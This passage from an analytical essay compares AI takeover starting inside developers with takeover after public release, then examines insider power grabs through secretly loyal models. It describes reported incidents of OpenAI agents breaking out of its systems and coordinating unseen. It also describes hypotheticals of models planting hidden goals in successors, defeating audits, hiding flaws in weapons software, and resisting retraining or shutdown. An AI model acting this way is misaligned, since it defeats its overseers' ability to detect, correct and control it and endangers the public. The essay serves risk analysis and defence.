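| Physical systems | Few beyond the data centres | Potentially factories, vehicles, robots and weapons |
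| Visibility to outsiders | Mostly company reports and leaks | Millions of users and independent testers |
| Rival AIs | Outside the company, probably slightly behind | Working alongside it |
| Shutdown | One owner and a limited number of sites | Many users who depend on it, and some copies beyond recall |
| Warning time | Possibly months | Probably years, with many ambiguous incidents |

The larger number of copies after release may be less useful to a misaligned AI than it looks. A copy working for a bank has no obvious way to find one working for a hospital, whereas research agents often use the same servers. (The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages on a German wiki found one way round this.)

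A developer can still withdraw a closed model after public release, because customers never receive its weights, so shutdown is also technically less different in the two cases than it looks. Nobody can withdraw an open model this way. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's figures, so capabilities that a company can withdraw at first may be impossible to recall within months. For closed models, the harder problem is people's dependence on AI. Karnofsky points out that people who shut down every AI they caught misbehaving might have great trouble getting useful work out of their servers and robots.

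### Why the inside could be the more dangerous start

A company's staff get its strongest model first, when it has had the least outside testing. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have weaker incentives to make an internal model safe. A public failure loses them customers and damages their reputation, while an internal one may do them no visible harm. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers in a hurry have a reason to skip them. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many faults only when something goes wrong during internal use.

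The introduction of Claude Mythos Preview partly fits this description. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough about the model that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. The model passed, but internal use later revealed problems in Anthropic's safety processes. A day is a very short time to review a model that Anthropic would later decide was too dangerous to release generally.

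Most of the evidence of agents misbehaving also comes from inside developers. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that many of the publicly known incidents at OpenAI involved internal models it had never planned to release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it wanted development to be safe for both internal and released models, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Tests in which OpenAI switched safeguards off account for some of the difference between internal and released models, so the incidents don't measure how often its agents misbehave in ordinary internal work.

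Outsiders helped uncover some of these cases, but only because the agents had left OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had only altered a training dataset, other companies would have had nothing to notice.

The strongest reason to worry more about takeover from inside a developer is probably that AIs deployed there could influence later models. A developer could replace a misaligned customer-service agent, but a misaligned research agent might already have helped train the model that replaces it.

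### Why the inside could be safer

A company can stop its own models without asking anyone. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models within about a week of delaying a release. Stopping a widely used model would be much harder, because every hospital, bank and government department that relied on it would have to replace it or manage without it.

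Internal copies also have few ways of affecting the physical world. They may control a large part of a research cluster, but they don't run power stations or command armies. After public release, customers may give AI control of these things. An AI that already operated factories and drones could skip building a headquarters, which is the slowest and most visible part of Karnofsky's scenario.

The developer can also monitor its own agents more closely. It can record what they do without the privacy restrictions that customers expect, and study their weights and written reasoning together. One well-run company could in principle be much easier to protect than millions of careless customers, but OpenAI's agents ran a message board on its servers for weeks without the leaders responsible for incidents knowing.

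Which path is more likely depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If a few months of internal research can produce a far more capable successor, a misaligned AI gains more from influencing that research than from controlling a few more factories. Slow progress gives AI time to spread first. Christiano thought in 2019 that faster progress made the broad deployment in his story less likely, and that the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI lab. Evidence on the software feedback loop is mixed and rules out neither path.

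### Compromised inside, released everywhere

A takeover could also use both paths. Suppose an internal model adds a few thousand examples to its successor's training data that give the successor a hidden goal. The successor passes its tests, and the company releases it. Customers then connect it to their accounts, factories and government offices, which the first model could never have reached. The successor behaves normally until it has enough control to act on its goal.

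The successor would need to keep its goal through the rest of its training and hide it from very many users, but it wouldn't have to break out of the company or recruit anyone. Ngo suggests that a model with control of the servers might instead add a hidden instruction to customers' AI. This would be quicker and easier to carry out, but the instruction would also be easier to find and remove.

Keeping the strongest model in house might not prevent this. A company can train a cheaper model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation, and sell only the cheaper one. If the large model was misaligned, the cheaper one could inherit some of its faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained those two cheaper models with "similar methods" to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Similar methods could produce similar faults even without distillation, though they wouldn't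 necessarily give the models a common goal.

### How far internal models run ahead

According to published dates, the delay before release has ranged from weeks to more than a year. It was six months for GPT-4. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far* reports that the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview 15 weeks earlier.

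Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the gap in capabilities that such a delay creates. The four-month lag of open models corresponds to eight points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress inside Anthropic was about as fast, its staff were nearly that far ahead of the public for those 15 weeks. This lead is useful, but much smaller than OpenBrain's lead over the public by late 2027 in *AI 2027*.

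Some models are never released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

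OpenAI has also published results from models that the public can't use, such as the disproof of a geometry conjecture by its long-running internal model. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they can't learn from it how good the model is at other work or how it behaves when it gets stuck.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave clear answers on whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected them to release it, and six gave more qualified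 answers, some saying it would depend on the company.

The interviewees expected secrecy mainly because selling such a model would help competitors do research too, a concern that came up in 12 interviews. Ten interviewees mentioned limited compute. One former employee of an AI company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so using it to serve customers would be wasteful.

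But saving on salaries doesn't bring in the revenue a company needs to pay its bills. Financial pressure to release came up in ten interviews, and one startup founder said that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Investors want growing revenue, and customers will go elsewhere if a rival sells something better. Some interviewees also thought the government would step in, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such a model to itself.

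The participants were a small and unrepresentative group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through personal connections, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. "Internal" also generally meant withheld from the public, so a model the government could inspect might still count as internal. The reasons people gave are more informative than the exact split.

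OpenAI's behaviour in early 2026 supports both sides. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that the company decided to close Sora, its video app, partly to free computing power for a new model. The public therefore lost a product partly because compute was scarce. But Altman told staff that the new model could "really accelerate the economy", and OpenAI was considering it as the basis for another product.

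A company can also compromise by selling a weaker model and keeping its best one for research. This seems more likely than complete secrecy because it brings in revenue without giving rivals the company's strongest model. A takeover could still begin inside the company while AI spread through the economy.

### Signs that would favour each path

One forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of fast progress to come. Other signs of the internal-first path would be a growing delay before release, a rising share of compute going to internal agents, and new models that arrive faster than staff can study the previous ones. If a company turned away paying customers to free chips for its own AI researchers, that would be particularly strong evidence, because the company would be giving up revenue.

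Takeover after public release would look more likely if companies kept releasing their best models within weeks and open models stayed close behind, or if customers gave AI control of physical systems before AI could do research alone. Governments could check for dependence on AI by testing whether a hospital or a military unit can still work with its AI switched off. Frequent small failures would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that people are catching problems early or that the problems are spreading.

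Safety concerns could lead developers to keep more models internal. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reported in November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' internal models could be safely released. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but does little to prevent an internal takeover if the company keeps using the model for research. It would be more reassuring if companies also restricted internal use of models they considered too dangerous to release.

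## Insider power grabs at an AI developer

Limiting a dangerous model to a few trusted people makes theft and careless use less likely, but it also gives those people a capability nobody else has. In the takeover argument, the copies doing a company's research pursue their own goals. With the same access to chips, code and later models, those copies could instead help a chief executive, a small group of senior staff or a government official seize power.

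### Fewer people to persuade

Taking over a country has usually required help from many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Amodei points out that even the people who carry out an autocrat's orders often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could get round this obstacle by giving the work to AI. Davidson discussed the report in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk research. According to *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black-box audits*, a post on LessWrong, the report identifies three risk factors:

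- Singular loyalty: an institution's leaders have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Secret loyalty: somebody has trained an AI to serve a particular person or group, and others would find this hard to detect.
- Exclusive access: only a few people can use capabilities that would help with a coup, such as great skill at hacking or military planning.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be reported. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, if each person has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is about 8% with 50 people (0.95⁵⁰) and about 86% with three. This assumes that the AI doing the rest of the work never reports anything, so the AI's loyalty matters as much as the number of people. Plotters who replaced 47 people with thousands of AI copies that refused illegal orders would be worse off.

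Stix and colleagues, who draw on the Forethought report, describe several ways to carry out the coup itself. The plotters could exploit military AI that follows illegal orders, hack into automated weapons, or develop new weapons in secret. They could also paralyse the official response before anyone organised resistance. Taking over automated weapons works only if the armed forces already use many of them, but an insider could plant a hidden loyalty in AI systems long before then and wait.

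### Loyalties hidden in a model

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The paper calls this actor the principal, which could be, for example, a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

A secret loyalty can be much more flexible than an ordinary backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone planting a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from such fixed responses to models that continuously judge for themselves when and how to help their principal. A flexible model would be far more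 useful in a takeover because nobody would have to foresee every opportunity. Auditors would also have no single trigger to look for.

Researchers have already built simple versions of secretly loyal models. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black-box audits* describes four, trained from small open models, that encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Black-box audits, which examine a model's behaviour without looking inside it, mostly missed the loyalty. Auditors did better when they knew which politician to ask about, but their detection rate was still low overall. Checking the training data revealed the loyalty.

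These models persuade users but don't make plans of their own, so the experiment is evidence about concealment and not about whether AI could run a coup. Data checks worked, which is encouraging, but an executive might be able to decide who sees the data.

Auditors can at least practise on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that direct questioning doesn't reveal.

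Some AI products provide cruder examples. The 2026 position paper mentions a publicly deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Stix and colleagues cite reports that the standing instructions of xAI's Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Neither case involves an attempt to take power, but both show how a model that millions of people use can end up favouring particular people. A loyalty in a model's weights is much harder to find than one in its written instructions, which anyone who obtains them can read.

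### Power that builds up unseen

Stix and colleagues describe one scenario in which an AI escapes control and another in which people gain too much power from AI that works as intended. In the second, better software speeds up a company's research without outsiders noticing. Its AI workforce then outcompetes other businesses faster than regulators can investigate. Unions have little leverage because the company has few human workers. Governments come to depend on its AI for strategic work, and perhaps on advice from internal models that nobody outside the company can examine. The company's leaders could end up with much of the government's power without having planned to take it.

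A deliberate power grab could start with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may begin with harmless uses and drift into pursuing their own ends. The model can write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, without the human intermediaries and paper trail that corporate abuses usually involve. Stix and colleagues think a company might restrict access this tightly just to prevent leaks. In the narrowest arrangement they describe, only the chief executive can use the model, so even the board can't check what it does.

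Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks such companies fourth among the actors he fears could use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that much of what a company would need to do to seize power would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious".

He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let any one person use large amounts of compute without accountability. The compute promise most directly addresses exclusive access. Auditors could check it against usage records, provided the person using the compute couldn't alter them.

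### A chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, describes an insider power grab in detail. The scenario reuses OpenBrain and its models from *AI 2027*, but assumes that developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend. It also assumes that checking an AI's goals is harder than instilling them, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power.

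In July 2027, the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He lacks the technical skill to plant a secret loyalty and doesn't dare ask his engineers. Instead he consults a helpful-only copy of Agent-3 that keeps no record of their conversations. The copy already briefs him on the company's work, so it can identify where the development process is weakest. It tells him that a team of copies could plant the loyalty if someone disabled certain monitors and gave them access to some databases and chips.

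He already has many of the permissions, and he gets the rest by telling a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating spies. The copies then train OpenBrain's models on corrupted data, which makes Agent-4 secretly loyal to him. The government later creates an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but too late to prevent this. Agent-4 talks other committee members out of grabbing power for themselves and passes its loyalty on to Agent-5.

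Next, OpenBrain lobbies the government to combine all American AI computing in one project. Suspicious rivals get permission to test Agent-5 with their own AIs, but it recognises and defeats the tests. Agent-5 later writes software with hidden flaws for the army's autonomous weapons and promotes the chief executive on social media. An ally of the chief executive wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him an adviser, and he gradually becomes the real decision-maker without needing a coup.

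The AI Futures Project admits that two of its assumptions are in tension, because people who can't tell what goals an AI has will struggle to confirm that they have given it the right ones. The chief executive has the same problem, since his only evidence that the AI is loyal to him is what it tells him.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover. Combining this with Clymer's 40% chance of AI takeover gives an overall chance of 1.2% to 12%. In a forum version of the scenario, Kastner says it is one of a few stories that seem about equally likely to him.

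A commenter on the LessWrong version is more doubtful and guesses, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI would multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by no more than ten. If the odds were otherwise one in a thousand, a tenfold increase would raise them to about 1%. The objection is strongest against the social media campaign, since nobody knows how far such campaigns can shift political power. Flaws hidden in autonomous weapons would give the chief executive a more direct route to power.

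### How the two dangers compare

| | Takeover by misaligned AI | Insider power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the plan | The AI copies | A person or small group, perhaps on AI advice |
| Must the AI be misaligned? | Yes | No, but it must be willing to help |
| Who could notice | Staff, company leaders and outside evaluators | The same people, unless the plotters control what they see |
| What must go right for the plotters | The copies coordinate, hide their goals and keep control | The insider gets access, and the AI stays loyal and keeps the secret |
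| Who could stop it early | The company's leaders, by switching the AI off | A board, government or group of staff able to overrule the insider |

An insider power grab and an AI takeover both depend on secret models, thin oversight and control over how the company trains its next model. But a chief executive starts with legal authority that a misaligned AI would have to obtain by deceit. He can order an investigation, dismiss a sceptic or tell the security team to ignore an alert. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent an insider takeover much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. That seems right, because much of the prevention is ordinary security, such as applying the same access rules to the chief executive as to everyone else.

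Finding a government willing to check is harder if the insider is an official. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* argues that the American executive branch has strong reason to test whether AI favours its developer, but not whether it favours the executive branch's own leaders. Tests by a court or legislature would help if those bodies had the necessary access and expertise.

### Where the remedies conflict

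Many precautions work against both insider power grabs and AI takeover. Planting a hidden goal is harder if independent people check the training data, nobody can delete the logs, and changes to permissions need two signatures. Forethought's coup report recommends strong information security and auditing models for secret loyalties, which would also hinder a misaligned AI.

An AI that does whatever its developer's leadership tells it won't take over on its own, but it will help the chief executive do so if ordered to. Training it to refuse illegitimate orders makes a coup harder, but a model with poor judgement might decide that retraining it or shutting it down was illegitimate. One compromise is an AI that may refuse to help with a task but never resists when people stop or retrain it. An insider could still retrain it to stop refusing, so this works only if somebody else oversees the training.

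The AI Futures Project suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful AI, including those used internally, to follow the published rules for its behaviour. This would rule out the helpful-only model that makes Kastner's plot possible. A company that still needed such models for safety tests could record every conversation with them and bar anyone, including the chief executive, from using one alone.

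Emergency powers raise a similar problem. One person should be able to stop a misaligned AI without waiting for a committee, but requiring a committee's approval makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power. A company could let any of several people halt its models, but require all of them to agree before anyone changes the models' goals.

Concentrating AI development in one project can give developers more time to make AI safe, but it can also make a power grab harder to prevent. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the president gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which buys time for safety work, but in Kastner's scenario the same policy removes the chief executive's competitors.

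### When both dangers are present

From the outside, a loyal AI helping an executive seize power looks basically identical to a misaligned AI using him to gain power for itself. The AI Futures Project hopes this might deter some people from attempting a power grab, since they would need to be unreasonably confident that the AI was on their side.

The AI's willingness to help should make an executive more suspicious. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned and would gladly join a plot for its own reasons. If it isn't misaligned, he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it would agree. The chance that a model which agrees is misaligned is then:

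0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 25%

An insider considering a power grab can't learn anything from a helpful-only model's agreement, because it would agree either way. A misaligned AI might prompt the power grab before he asks for help. It could exaggerate the government's plans to remove him, as Agent-4 exaggerates risks to the committee, and let him think the plot was his own idea.

A coup attempt would also weaken the defences against misaligned AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone using AI to seize power has to trust it with a lot and can't easily have other people control it. Kastner's chief executive switches off monitors that would also catch an AI acting for itself. If he were caught partway through, the company would still have to find out what the copies had done. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 used keys that earlier agents had left behind, and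 a misaligned model could similarly exploit a plotter's unfinished work.

A secret loyalty could outlast the chief executive it serves. If he died after two or three generations of models had passed it on, a narrow backdoor would still respond to its trigger, so anyone who discovered the trigger could use it. A model with a broader loyalty might keep acting on its own idea of what he would have wanted, while hiding this from its auditors. Nobody would be directing it, so for practical purposes it would be misaligned.

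### Law, boards, staff and rivals

A coup is a serious crime, which will deter many people, but an insider's first steps can look like ordinary management, such as requesting access to a database or starting a confidential investigation. How well AI laws would cover them is also unclear. Stix and colleagues think the EU's AI Act could reasonably apply to internal use, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A gradual political takeover would probably fall outside California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents.

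A board can dismiss a chief executive, but only if it learns what he is doing. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can prevent a power grab, since it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. The AI Futures Project quotes an early email from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warning against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". A board could guard against this by having its own technical staff and independent access to the logs. Otherwise it may be relying on reports written by the AI it should be investigating.

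Employees can refuse to help or can alert outsiders, but Kastner's chief executive needs only a few employees, who think they are helping to catch spies. Real plotters might also recruit accomplices who know about the plot. This would give them more access, but more people could betray them.

Rival companies are probably the strongest check at present. The AI Futures Project accepts that a small group would find it harder to act alone if several developers stayed close in capability. Kastner's scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months, but the median lead in Epoch AI's public figures is about seven weeks. With a lead that short, rivals' AIs might be capable enough to audit the leader's AIs properly, and the auditors would at least know whose influence to look for.
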